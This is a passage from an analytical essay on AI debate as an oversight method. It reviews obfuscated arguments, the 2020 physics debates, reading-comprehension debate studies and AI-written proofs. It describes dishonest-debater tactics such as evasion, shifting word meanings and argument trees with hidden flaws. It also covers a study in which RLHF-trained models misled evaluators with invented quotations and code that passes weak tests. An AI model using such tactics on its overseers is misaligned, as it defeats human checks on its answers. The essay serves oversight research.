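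People can also recognise that an argument is weak without changing their decision much. *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse* describes a study in which people eligible for jury service read expert testimony of different strengths. They could tell strong testimony from weak, but their verdicts did not consistently reflect the difference. Similarly, people can go on believing misinformation after someone has retracted or corrected it, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Bago and colleagues suggest that deliberation might make corrections easier to accept, but they did not test this.

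### Which step fails

Suppose Bob shows that 91 is 7 times 13, but the session ends before the judge can check the multiplication, which would take only a few more seconds. Bob has found and explained the flaw, so the failure is at acceptance. If Bob had instead pointed to a 300-digit number, given no factors, and told the judge to test every possible divisor, no session would be long enough, and Bob would have failed to explain the flaw in terms the judge could check. The distinction depends on how much work the rules expect of a careful judge, so experimenters need to set that amount in advance.

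If Bob knows that 91 is the problem but reaches the word limit before he can give its factors, he has found the flaw but failed to explain it, so the failure comes from the word limit. A higher limit would fix it, as it would for the misleading arguments mentioned earlier that take too long to rebut. The argument is not obfuscated, and the judge has not been careless. But a word limit can also hide a failure to find the flaw, since a debater who ran out of words may not have known what was wrong.

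When a judge reads a correct rebuttal and gives it no weight, the failure is usually at acceptance, provided the rebuttal contained something the judge could check. If Bob had only insisted that 91 is not prime, without naming a factor, the judge would have been right to discount his rebuttal, and the failure would have been at explaining.

### Is missing expertise a form of obfuscation?

The hardest case to classify is a flaw that only a specialist can understand, because it fits neither obfuscation nor inattention neatly. For example, an argument about superconductors might use an approximation where it does not apply. A physicist would see this at once, but a layperson would need two years of study to see why it matters. The physicist has found the flaw and the judge is paying attention, but the physicist cannot explain the flaw in a way the judge can understand.

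One reason to count it as obfuscation is that the judge is in much the same position. One debater says a step is wrong, the other says it is right, and the judge cannot tell which to believe, however careful they are. According to a reply under Barnes and Christiano's post, which supports this broader view, an obfuscated argument only has to look unsuspicious to the judge, even if an expert would find it suspicious.

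Another reason, given in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, is that a computation can be short in a form an AI can judge but far too long to write out in a form a human can judge. If translating it cubed the length, for example, a thousand steps would become a billion. The honest debater might understand the short version perfectly and still be unable to produce the long one.

The case against calling this argument obfuscated is that obfuscation depends on what an equally able opponent can find, and the physicist found the flaw immediately. If the definition depended on the judge's knowledge, the same argument would be obfuscated to a layperson but not to another physicist, and almost any argument would qualify if the judge were ignorant enough. Every debate in which a layperson failed to follow a good rebuttal would then count as evidence of obfuscation, and the term would no longer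 describe a distinct problem.

A better-qualified judge could settle the dispute about superconductors, and so might an assistant who taught the judge the relevant physics, but neither would help against a flaw that no debater can find. This difference may shrink as AI systems improve, because some questions may have no human specialist. It still matters for experiments with people and current models, where researchers can often find an expert to check a disputed step.

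The narrower usage is better for interpreting such experiments. If the honest debater can name the faulty step and a specialist would agree, the argument is not obfuscated, and the debater has failed only to explain the flaw to the judge. But suppose the physicist faces a thousand steps written for laypeople and knows from experience that the conclusion is wrong, but can't find the false step. Then the argument is obfuscated, even though the physicist is an expert and the judge is not.

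## The 2020 physics debates

Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments after running into what looked like them in practice. In 2019 and 2020, a small team at OpenAI had people play the two AI debaters and the judge. The debaters knew physics and the judges did not.

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, explains the purpose of the debates using the example of a layperson who pays a physicist according to how good the answers look. This gives the physicist a reason to give lazy or wrong answers. The team wanted rules under which the physicist would earn more by being right. Similar rules might work for training an AI system that knows more than its supervisors.

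### Puzzles with known answers

Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, L. C. Epstein's book of short puzzles that take careful thought but little mathematics. In one of them, three baths are full to the brim and an iceberg floats in each. The first iceberg contains an air bubble, the second a pocket of unfrozen water, and the third a railway spike. What happens to the water levels when the ice melts? According to neorich in *icebergs in baths what happens to water level*, the book's answer is that the first two baths stay full and the level in the third goes down.

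A floating object displaces its own weight in water. Melted ice weighs the same as the ice did, so it exactly fills the space the iceberg took up below the surface, and the air in the bubble weighs almost nothing. The spike, however, sinks to the bottom. While the iceberg carried the spike, the spike displaced its own weight in water, but now it displaces only its own volume, which is much less.

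The team wanted puzzles that attentive judges often got wrong, that the debaters understood well, and that no single simple argument could settle. They dropped a question about slinkies because, although videos showed what happened, no one on the team could easily explain why.

The team first planned to collect many verdicts and compare them with two baselines: how often judges were right before reading anything, and how often they were right after reading one explanation of a correct or incorrect answer. They replaced this plan with the goal that judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate, and that dishonest answers should feel fundamentally disadvantaged to everyone involved. This let the team quickly see whether a set of rules was failing and change it, but the project produced examples and impressions rather than statistics as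 a result. Barnes later told Filan that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for the work.

### Closing the loopholes

In the earliest debates, the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. Dishonest debaters often escaped by being evasive. In a debate about icebergs, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly. The dishonest side avoided answering by pretending not to know what "density varying" meant and asking a question of its own. Dishonest debaters also broke problems down misleadingly and then made claims that were individually true.

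The team therefore introduced structured rounds. Each debater made two to four claims within a 250-character limit and could object to the other's claims. The opponent could accept an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection became the subject of the next round, and the judge's verdict on the last round decided the whole debate. The 2019 rules made the test deliberately harsh by letting the dishonest debater choose which dispute to pursue.

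The structure exposed further problems, and by the end of 2020 the team had changed the rules several times:

| Problem | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Dodging questions | Each round takes up one disputed claim |
| True claims that together mislead | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Words that change their meaning | Debaters can cross-examine each other |
| Returning to the same question endlessly | Choosing the next dispute costs a debater a small part of their score |
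| Uncertain claims | Debaters state probabilities, and the scoring rewards accurate ones |
| Unclear puzzles | Someone who cannot see the debate answers questions about the wording |

The iceberg puzzle shows why cross-examination was necessary. A dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, which does sink lower, or the ice and the air together, whose displacement does not change. If the honest debater attacked either half of the argument, the dishonest debater could choose the meaning that protected it.

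The remedy was to question a copy of the debater from before the attack, but the debaters were people and could not be copied. One substitute was to go back and replay the debate whenever an answer surprised the other side. Another was to bring in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement and had to say what it meant.

Honest debaters can lose to evasion and ambiguity even when they know exactly what is wrong with an argument, so these tactics are not signs of obfuscation. However, making debaters give up points to choose which part of an argument to dispute works only if the honest debater knows where the flaw is. Barnes explained to Filan that an honest debater can give up points several times to steer towards a real mistake, then win them back on reaching it. A dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument keeps giving up points without finding a mistake, and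 so does an honest debater who attacks an obfuscated one.

### Were the judges paying attention?

The team first recruited judges from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, where workers tend to finish tasks as fast as they can. The team then switched to better judges, who could also interact with the debaters. According to Barnes and colleagues, the debates still did not work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

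In August 2020, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* described a process for selecting good judges from Mechanical Turk. These judges would have five minutes to judge the final round. The team offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters. It also looked for opponents who were good at deception and believed that a dishonest strategy should win.

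Poor judging was still a problem in December. Barnes and Christiano attribute poor verdicts from workers recruited through Positly, a service that finds participants for online studies, at least partly to inattention or weak critical reasoning. They responded with a screening test that required prospective judges to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. The physics requirement made sure the debate questions would still be hard for the judges.

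A test like this should remove many careless people. Suppose half of the applicants are careful and answer each reasoning question correctly 90% of the time, while the other half are careless and do so 60% of the time. Then 59% of the careful applicants would pass (0.9^5), but only 8% of the careless ones (0.6^5), so about 12% of those who passed would be careless. However, someone who concentrates on five short questions may still skim a debate about buoyancy. Barnes and Christiano do not report how accurate judges were before and after the screening, so it is unclear how much it helped. The screening also could not make up for a lack of expertise, since it deliberately selected people without expertise.

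The judges who spent an hour and still made errors are better evidence that inattention wasn't the whole explanation. But the dishonest side in their debates could still dodge questions and shift the meaning of words, so their errors don't show that the arguments were obfuscated.

The evidence for obfuscation comes from what the debaters could and could not do with particular arguments, not from the judges' verdicts. Inattentive judging therefore cannot explain it, but the evidence also does not show how often a careful judge would have accepted those arguments.

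### An argument Barnes could not refute

The team had already run into the problem in 2019, in a debate where Barnes played both sides. The question was which of two pipes squirts water farther. Barnes was confident that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side appealed to Bernoulli's principle, according to which a moving fluid has lower pressure where it flows faster. This suggested that one pipe had higher pressure, which should make its water squirt farther.

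Barnes, the honest debater, was fairly sure that this was wrong but could not say which step was at fault. The error may be in the step from pressure to distance. Water leaving an open pipe is at the pressure of the surrounding air, whatever the pressure was further back, so higher pressure inside one pipe does not necessarily send its water farther.

One person played both sides, so neither side could have known more than the other, which is consistent with an obfuscated argument. But an obfuscated argument has to be too large to search, and this one had only a handful of steps. Barnes needed a better understanding of fluids, which a specialist could have supplied. The example is closer to a case of missing expertise, except that the debater lacked it as well as the judge.

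Barnes might also have won by relying on the perpetual motion argument, which was simpler and perhaps more convincing. Barnes and colleagues did not want debates to work that way. If judges had to weigh two whole arguments against each other, debate would probably fail in subjects they did not understand.

### The argument trees

By December 2020 Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. They published three examples as argument trees, one each about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string.

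Each node in a tree is a question with an honest answer and a dishonest one. The dishonest answers to the questions below a node are supposed to imply the dishonest answer at that node. A tree is flawed if this implication fails somewhere or if one of the dishonest answers is obviously worse than the honest one. In the tree that Barnes and Christiano use to explain the notation, the dishonest answer at the top is "It speeds up", and the dishonest debater answers yes to both of the questions below it.

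In a common version of the ball puzzle, a ball circles a pole while its string winds round the pole and gets shorter. If friction and gravity play no part, the ball's speed stays the same, because the string always pulls at right angles to the ball's motion and so gives it no energy. People may expect the ball to speed up because skaters spin faster when they pull in their arms.

A good physicist would quickly see what is wrong with the comparison to a skater, so an obfuscated argument has to use less familiar claims. Suppose Alice says that the string's pull more than doubles during the next turn, and that if it does, the ball must be speeding up. At constant speed, the pull is inversely proportional to the length of string still free. If the turn uses up a third of that length, the pull rises by only half, so Alice's first claim is false and her second is true. If the turn uses up two thirds,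 the pull triples, so her first claim is true and her second is false. Until Bob does the calculation, he knows that one of the claims is false but not which.

Bob can settle this invented example with a line of algebra. A real obfuscated tree must have subclaims at every level that neither debater can settle so easily. Barnes and Christiano say that it is unclear which half contains the mistake at all the early branch points of their trees, and that they know of no easier way to find it than looking at every node.

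A reader of their post noticed that the honest debater's probabilities in the ball tree were what one would expect from someone who knew only that the conclusion was false. The debater had doubted every part equally. An honest debater would respond this way to an obfuscated argument, but so might someone who had not yet studied the argument closely.

### How the honest trees compare

Honest arguments were large too. Barnes and Christiano published two partial trees for correct answers, and each already had around 30 nodes when less than half of it had been expanded. In the tree for the puzzle about three icebergs, only one branch had reached a leaf.

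The debaters disagreed only slightly at the leaves. In the largest disagreement, one side put the probability at about 100% and the other at 96%. Small differences like this compound over many steps. If an argument depends on 30 independent steps, each with a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 29%.

The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater at a leaf, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. The threshold was this high because they based the scoring on a logarithmic measure of how well the stated probabilities match the truth. Suppose the honest debater says a claim is 99.99% likely to be true and the dishonest one says 96%. The honest answer has the better expected score only if the judge is more than 99.3% sure that the claim is true, so a judge who is 98% sure would favour the dishonest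 debater.

An honest debater can therefore lose by failing to explain a true claim in terms the judge can check, even when there is no hidden flaw and the judge is paying attention. In the iceberg tree, the honest side would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one node, because its author had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia passages would be available to support it. The author would have had to restructure that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, including its slight buoyancy in air.

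### Do the trees meet the definition?

An argument counts as obfuscated only if both debaters know that its conclusion is false. This was usually true here, because the team chose puzzles with known answers that the debaters understood. But some puzzles were ambiguous enough that the debaters were unsure which answer was correct, so the team appointed someone to clarify the wording.

It is less certain that the trees contained only a few flaws. The method for building them should produce few, but Barnes and Christiano do not say how many each tree had. If a tree had many, an honest debater could have found one by picking branches at random.

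The trees were large for a debate, but an expert could probably have checked every node. If a dishonest tree had 70 nodes, roughly what the honest ones might have had when complete, spending two minutes on each would take less than two and a half hours. No comparably quick way exists to find the factors of RSA-2048. A debater can keep adding levels to a tree, but the published examples do not show that the flaws would have stayed hidden from an opponent who had an afternoon to look for them.

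It is also unclear whether an equally able opponent could find the flaws. The same reader asked whether the team had shown the arguments to other experts. The reply was "Not systematically", along with a wish that someone would. Without such a test, it is hard to tell whether nobody could find the flaws or a few people had just not found them yet.

The evidence is weakest on whether the honest debater could have convinced the judge that any real flaw should have been found. Barnes and Christiano could see no way to tell their obfuscated arguments from honest ones, but Barnes told Filan that the team had "eyeballed them". They do not report asking judges to sort honest argument trees from obfuscated ones. Such a test could also have shown whether judges can learn to recognise the style, as Barnes thought might be possible in mechanics.

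Barnes and Christiano say that dishonest debaters can "frequently" create such situations, but they also don't report how many debates they ran, how many the dishonest side won, or how many of those wins came from obfuscation. In August Barnes had written that if the rules held up, the team would probably bring in more opponents or offer prizes for dishonest wins. The December report instead presents a problem the team did not know how to fix.

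### Two readings

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally in prior empirical work", referring to these debates. They think this suggests that it is "a likely attractor state in some settings", meaning that debaters will tend to drift towards it. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, was also a main researcher on the 2019 project, so their view is well informed but not independent.

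The order of events gives this reading some support. The team came across the Bernoulli argument while trying to make debates work, not while looking for obfuscated arguments, and the problem became prominent after new rules had made evasion and ambiguity less useful. Barnes and Christiano say the benefit of obfuscation is less obvious in free-form debates because dishonest debaters have so many other tactics. If better rules keep removing the easier tricks, debaters who are rewarded for winning may turn to whichever tactics still work.

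A sceptic would answer that the team built the published trees to illustrate a tactic it had already identified. There are few examples, the people who judged them convincing had also designed them, and the human opponents had limited time. The rules may also have contributed, because they made the outcome depend on a single branch. An honest debater with a good general reason to reject the conclusion, like Barnes's point about perpetual motion, could not win with it. None of the debaters had been trained with rewards for winning, so the work could not show what such training leads to.

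The sceptic's reading fits the published evidence better. The trees make it plausible that people can write arguments whose flaws a comparable opponent will not find within a debate, but they do not show how common such arguments are or whether a longer search would expose the flaws. No such arguments have been reported in later debates with human judges. This is only mildly reassuring about AI systems, which might be capable of this strategy even if people are not naturally good at it, a point also made in the reply about other experts.

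## Human judges since 2020

After the physics debates, most experimenters turned to QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words, mostly science fiction short stories. People who read a whole story can usually answer the questions, but people who skim it often can't, so debaters who have read the story have an advantage over the judge. The researchers kept two answers to each question, the right one and a tempting wrong one, and had someone argue for each.

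### Debates about short stories

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid freelance writers to defend an answer in up to 500 characters, with one to three supporting quotations. Then 194 Mechanical Turk workers had 90 seconds to pick the right answer, with access to the whole story. They saw both the arguments and the quotations in some rounds, only the quotations in others, and neither in the rest. The quotations made the workers more accurate but the arguments did not, and workers did best with quotations alone.

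The results only partly support haste as an explanation. Half of the workers who saw arguments finished within 57 seconds, so the time limit did not stop them from reading on. In a pilot, accuracy was almost the same with limits between 60 and 120 seconds, and in the main experiment workers who took longer were no more accurate than the rest. But even two minutes is very short compared with the twenty or so it takes to read one of these stories at 250 words a minute.

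This experiment could not have shown any step of a refutation failing, because each writer argued for one answer without responding to the other side. Later in 2022, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, by much the same team, added replies. The judges, the better half of a group of 32 freelancers, had five minutes for each judgement and could abstain. With arguments and replies, they chose the right answer 72.2% of the time and the wrong one 20.7%, compared with 74.8% and 17.5% when they had only the story and quotations. These differences were not significant. When the scoring gave the judges more reason to abstain, they made fewer mistakes, but the arguments still made no significant difference.

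One question was about the main concern of an alien ship that is carrying off a group of people. The right answer was delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that anyone who wants captives in good condition is probably a bounty hunter. The opposing writer replied by quoting the ship, which says, "My masters merely wish to question and examine you." This writer found the flaw and explained it in terms the judge could check. If a judge still chose the bounty hunters, the refutation would have failed because the judge did not accept it.

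The experiment could have caught failures at any of the steps, but accuracy figures don't distinguish between them. Some wrong verdicts may have come from judges who ignored good replies, and others from replies that missed the point. Annotators rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, with higher marks for arguments supporting the correct answer, which makes it less likely that poor replies were the main problem. Perhaps the arguments added little for judges who could look things up in the story.

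Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story from the judges and removed the time limit. Most of the participants came from New York University's debate team. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations that the software verified. The judges could ask questions and decided when to stop. They gave the right verdict in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies. The highest achievable accuracy was probably about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong official answer.

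These judges depended on the debaters for everything they knew about the story, which may be why debate helped here and not in the earlier experiments. Michael and colleagues also point out that their debaters always had to expect another round in which the opponent could expose a lie.

They went through the lost debates and recorded what had gone wrong. Several causes could apply to the same debate. The last column of the table matches the main ones to the steps of a refutation:

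| What went wrong | Share of lost debates | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater left out important evidence | 46% | Finding or explaining |
| Judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater | 38% | Acceptance |
| Dishonest debater exploited a false intuition | 29% | Usually acceptance |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | No chance to reply |
| Honest debater did not respond to the other side | 21% | Finding or explaining |
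| Debate was confusing even for an attentive judge | 4% | Explaining |

This is the most direct evidence that honest debaters lose some debates because judges are inattentive, even without a time limit. But the percentages correspond to only about 24 lost debates, so inattention played a part in roughly nine and missing evidence in roughly eleven.

The scoring may have encouraged judges to stop early. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who was 90% sure would gain from another round only if they expected it to raise their confidence to about 93%. Requiring at least two rounds, as Michael and colleagues suggest, would be an easy remedy.

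*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with copies of GPT-4-Turbo. For every turn, the model wrote 16 versions of its argument and used the one that a second model rated most persuasive. The human judges could not see the story, but they had four weeks to answer 47 questions each. They were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after consultancy. Judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

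Khan and colleagues read the transcript of every debate that a human judge got wrong. The most common cause of error was a weak argument from the honest debater, who had usually chosen poor quotations. Judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who just read a finished transcript. If judges had mainly struggled to understand good explanations, asking for clarification should have helped. Both results suggest that judges usually erred because the honest debater hadn't given them a good refutation.

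This does not make the winning arguments obfuscated, even though an equally able opponent failed to answer them. The arguments were at most 150 words long, and the honest debater could draw on the whole story. Every reader given unlimited time with the story had answered these questions correctly, so it contained evidence that a better debater could have used.

### Why one quotation makes this a weak test

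Michael and colleagues knew about the 2020 work and report that obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in their debates. But their experiment gave debaters little opportunity to make such arguments, because the opponent had read everything that either side could cite. The average story was 27,700 characters long, or about 111 passages of 250 characters, the most that a debater could quote in one turn. An honest debater could reread the whole story in twenty minutes and might need only one passage from it.

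If Alice argues that the alien ship works for bounty hunters and supports this with a dozen subtle hints about its behaviour, Bob can respond without working out which hint is misleading. He can quote what the ship says about its masters, and the judge will see that the hints must be wrong somehow. The rules allowed this because the judge's decision was based on the whole exchange. Bob could not have won this way in the physics debates, where the outcome depended on a single branch.

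The choice of questions made obfuscation even less likely. Michael and colleagues used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. This kept the official answers reliable but excluded most cases in which an expert might sense that an answer is wrong without being able to say why. They also dropped questions that readers had marked as needing only a sentence or two of context. Supporting the right answer therefore usually took more than one quotation, though a single quotation could still refute an argument for the wrong one.

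Some questions about fiction have no decisive passage. In one example from Parrish and colleagues, the debaters disagree about which episode shows a space pilot's humility. Each side can quote several passages, and the judge has to weigh them. Michael and colleagues attributed only 4% of the lost debates, probably a single one, to an answer that depended on large inferences beyond the text. Even in a debate like that, both sides can see all the relevant passages and every step of the argument, but they disagree about how to read the passages.

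(Their abstract does say that human consultants won by "obfuscating the relevant evidence", which accounts for 52% of the errors in consultancy. This means that the consultant kept back a passage that would have given the answer away. An opponent who had read the story could simply have quoted it.)

Information asymmetry also makes the other steps of a refutation easier than they would be with a system that reasons better than its judge. The debaters' only advantage is access to the text, and each good quotation reduces it. Once a debater has quoted a passage, the judge can understand it as well as the debater can, which would not be true of the faulty step in the superconductor argument.

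The certified quotations also matter. When Khan and colleagues had debaters argue without them, AI judges became less accurate because the dishonest side could lie more easily. The researchers note that a debater could then invent a story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have no way to tell. Quotations alone worked better than quotations with arguments, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the evidence itself. Many disputes about science or policy lack evidence in such a convenient form.

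Finally, the judges rarely started with an opinion that the debaters had to overcome. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

High accuracy in these studies shows that people can usually follow a refutation if it comes with evidence they can check, but it shows very little about whether an honest debater could find the flaw in an argument too large to read.

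### Convincing answers and a three-minute limit

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied single answers without an opponent. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small models to answer QuALITY questions and to write programs, with automatic stand-ins for human ratings as the reward. People then judged outputs from before and after the training.

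For the QuALITY questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes to read the model's argument and check it against the full story. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. The models' answers were about as likely to be correct after training as before, but the evaluators judged them less accurately:

| Task | Source of the reward | Evaluators' accuracy | False positive rate |
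|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, 3 minutes | A model of how judges rate answers to such questions | 57.1% → 41.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, 3 minutes | A model of general chatbot preferences | 59.2% → 51.8% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, 10 minutes | Passing the two simplest tests | 68.7% → 54.3% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators kept trying after training. On the story questions, they used the full three minutes both before and after training. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training, 558 seconds instead of 540, and wrote slightly more tests. They also earned more for correct judgements.

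With more time, judges would probably have avoided most of their errors on the story questions. In three minutes, someone reading 250 words a minute can read 750 words, about 15% of a typical story. The trained model invented quotations and statistics or picked out misleading passages, and a reader who knew the story could have caught many of these tricks. Khan and colleagues cite a figure of 89% accuracy on hard QuALITY questions for people with access to the text and no time limit. However, those readers were not shown a persuasive argument for a wrong answer, and Wen and colleagues did not test longer time limits.

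More time might help evaluators less with the programs. They typically wrote a few simple tests, and after training the model produced faulty programs that passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3%. Evaluators still caught the untrained model's program more easily, because it often failed the first test they tried. The trained model also wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions, so evaluators had to rely more on testing.

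Someone who spends another hour writing simple tests may still miss such an error. But the official tests, which average 34 per problem, expose it within seconds, so it is not deeply hidden. A critic who found one input on which the program failed could show it to the evaluator, who would only have to run the program on that input.

Because there was no such critic, the experiment does not show whether the evaluators would have ignored a correct refutation.

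A critique on ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, disputes that ordinary training produced the effect. The critics examined the code and found that the reward models for the story questions were not given the stories, so they could reward an argument only for sounding plausible. The model in training was given only the beginning of each story. In about 87% of cases, that was not enough to answer the question, so the model could not learn to answer those questions correctly.

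The critics then repeated the training for one of the two story settings, with a newer model, the full stories and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% instead of staying flat. When they put the missing-text problems back but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They also found that about a third of the programming problems had been cut short, but thought this probably did not explain most of the effect there.

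The LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that many companies have to shorten texts for lack of computing power. They also say they deliberately withheld the story from one of the reward models to imitate people who have no time to check long sources.

The critics have the better case about training, because a company that wanted correct answers would normally give its model the text it needed. But the critics did not repeat the human study. However the model had learned to sound convincing, evaluators with three minutes and the full text of the story accepted about two thirds of its wrong answers.

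### Judges who already have an opinion

More time helps only if people use it to look for mistakes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge answers from GPT-4 after telling them that the system was usually, but not always, right. In one of the two studies, participants read a long answer and then did their own research online, some with advice from GPT-4 on how to do it. With or without the advice, they became more confident in the system's answers after the research, even when the answers were wrong.

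This is a reason not to assume that extra time alone will cure inattention. These people could check answers on the internet, and when the answers were wrong, checking made matters worse. Again, nobody argued against the system, so there was no refutation to accept or reject.

The other study came a little closer to a debate, because half of its 192 participants read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it freely. GPT-4 had answered 75% of the study's questions correctly, so a participant who always agreed with it would have scored 75%. Reading both arguments made participants more accurate on the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, but not overall. An argument for the other side can apparently counteract some of people's trust in a system, even when it isn't a rebuttal.

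Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people helped by a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot alone and people working alone. Part of the success came from people who knew things the chatbot did not. On questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. They may have sent more messages because they found the question harder, but there is little sign that they exposed the chatbot's errors by cross-examining it.

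People also bring beliefs about the subject. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) had people judge debates about disputed factual claims, and these judges were right 70.1% of the time. Language models judging in the role of a particular kind of person did significantly better, so the debates may have contained evidence that the human judges did not use. But the models may also have started with more information about the topics, and some judged debates tailored to their role.

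The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, in which debate made people more accurate, was designed around participants' existing beliefs. About half of the participants began with a false view of the technology being discussed, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Participants then had to decide whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for such aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the question, each taking three turns of at most 100 words.

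This experiment avoids one weakness of the QuALITY studies, because the debaters knew more than the participants without relying on a hidden text. But the flaws were again easy to find, since anyone who looked up the history of supersonic flight would see which side was wrong. More than 40% of participants still chose the false statement after reading the debate. A change in accuracy does not show how many of them dismissed a good refutation and how many were never given one.

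Two further results suggest that the judges caused much of the problem. Carro and colleagues asked some participants about a related topic after the debate, such as whether an accident in 2000 had involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily be due to chance. People who had given up the false view should have found the second question easier too. In a separate experiment with groups of judges, a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Pooling verdicts can cancel out individual lapses in reading or reasoning, but it would not have helped much if the transcripts had contained no usable refutation.

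### Experts who check proofs

The judges in all these studies were laypeople, or had only a few minutes, or both. Mathematicians who check proofs have expertise and more time, and they still miss errors. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found the flaw eleven years later. One step in the proof swaps colours along two chains of regions. Each swap is harmless alone, but Heawood constructed a map on which doing both gives two neighbours the same colour.

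The flaw in Kempe's proof was hard to find and easy to explain, like a wrong step in a debate that only one debater has noticed. It did not depend on length, since Kempe's paper was only a few pages long. Heawood found the flaw within eleven years, but this does not show that an opponent of Kempe's ability would have found it with the effort Kempe had spent on the proof, which is what matters for obfuscation.

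AI systems now produce wrong proofs much faster. In *First Proof* (February 2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own research, whose answers they had kept secret, and invited anyone to try to solve them with AI. The organisers had not planned any formal grading. They found some of the solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness", according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*.

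Part of the difficulty was that the systems made mistakes no human who understood the vocabulary would make, as Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, explained in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Mathematicians normally take fluent use of advanced concepts as a sign that an author has the basics right, so a reader who relies on that sign will check the wrong places.

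For the next round, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten new problems to four AI systems, which had at most 24 hours to solve them. The organisers brought in thirty specialists to grade the 39 solutions, mostly at a two-day meeting. Two or three specialists read each solution, which could be up to 12 pages long. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution was correct or needed only minor revisions.

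The referees often noticed that the AI solutions were meticulous in the routine parts but brief in the hardest steps, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments" or to a paper that did not contain the result. This can mislead a reader who judges a proof by its general level of care. But it is almost the opposite of an obfuscated argument, in which every step looks equally likely to be wrong, because a referee who knows the pattern can focus on the hardest steps.

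Thirty people working for two days comes to about one and a half working days per solution, counting the time of everyone who refereed it. This is hard to compare with a day of computing, but the referees clearly did not need vastly more time to find errors than the systems had needed to make them.

The referees often disagreed about errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used their reports to build a test for AI checkers. It left out one of the four systems because that system's proofs contained so many errors, then kept only the solutions on which the referees agreed, which left 16 of about 30. Those 16 included 13 flawed proofs with 24 errors in total, or nearly two each. Some of the disagreements may have been only about how serious an error was. Still, if specialists with ample time differ on almost half of the cases, one expert's verdict is an unreliable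 standard for judging whether a refutation was correct.

Other AI systems have found errors that people and earlier AI checks missed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checker called OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven papers that OpenAI had released on central problems in mathematics. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, and outside experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions held after the proofs were revised.

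In another case from the same paper, a mathematician named Nie used AI to prove the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. An early draft passed twelve rounds of checking by three AI systems. OSVerify then found an error that affected three places and suggested how to fix them, using GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than some of those that had found nothing. A better method was enough to find the error, though anyone who had stopped after the twelfth round might have concluded that no equally able checker could find one.

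Errors can also last for a long time in widely used material. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) cites a review of FrontierMath, a set of 350 difficult mathematics problems for testing AI. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review by Epoch AI, a research organisation, flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June, human reviewers had revised 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set. The benchmark dates from 2024, so some of these errors may have gone unnoticed for more than a year. Once people checked systematically, they found and corrected the errors in weeks.

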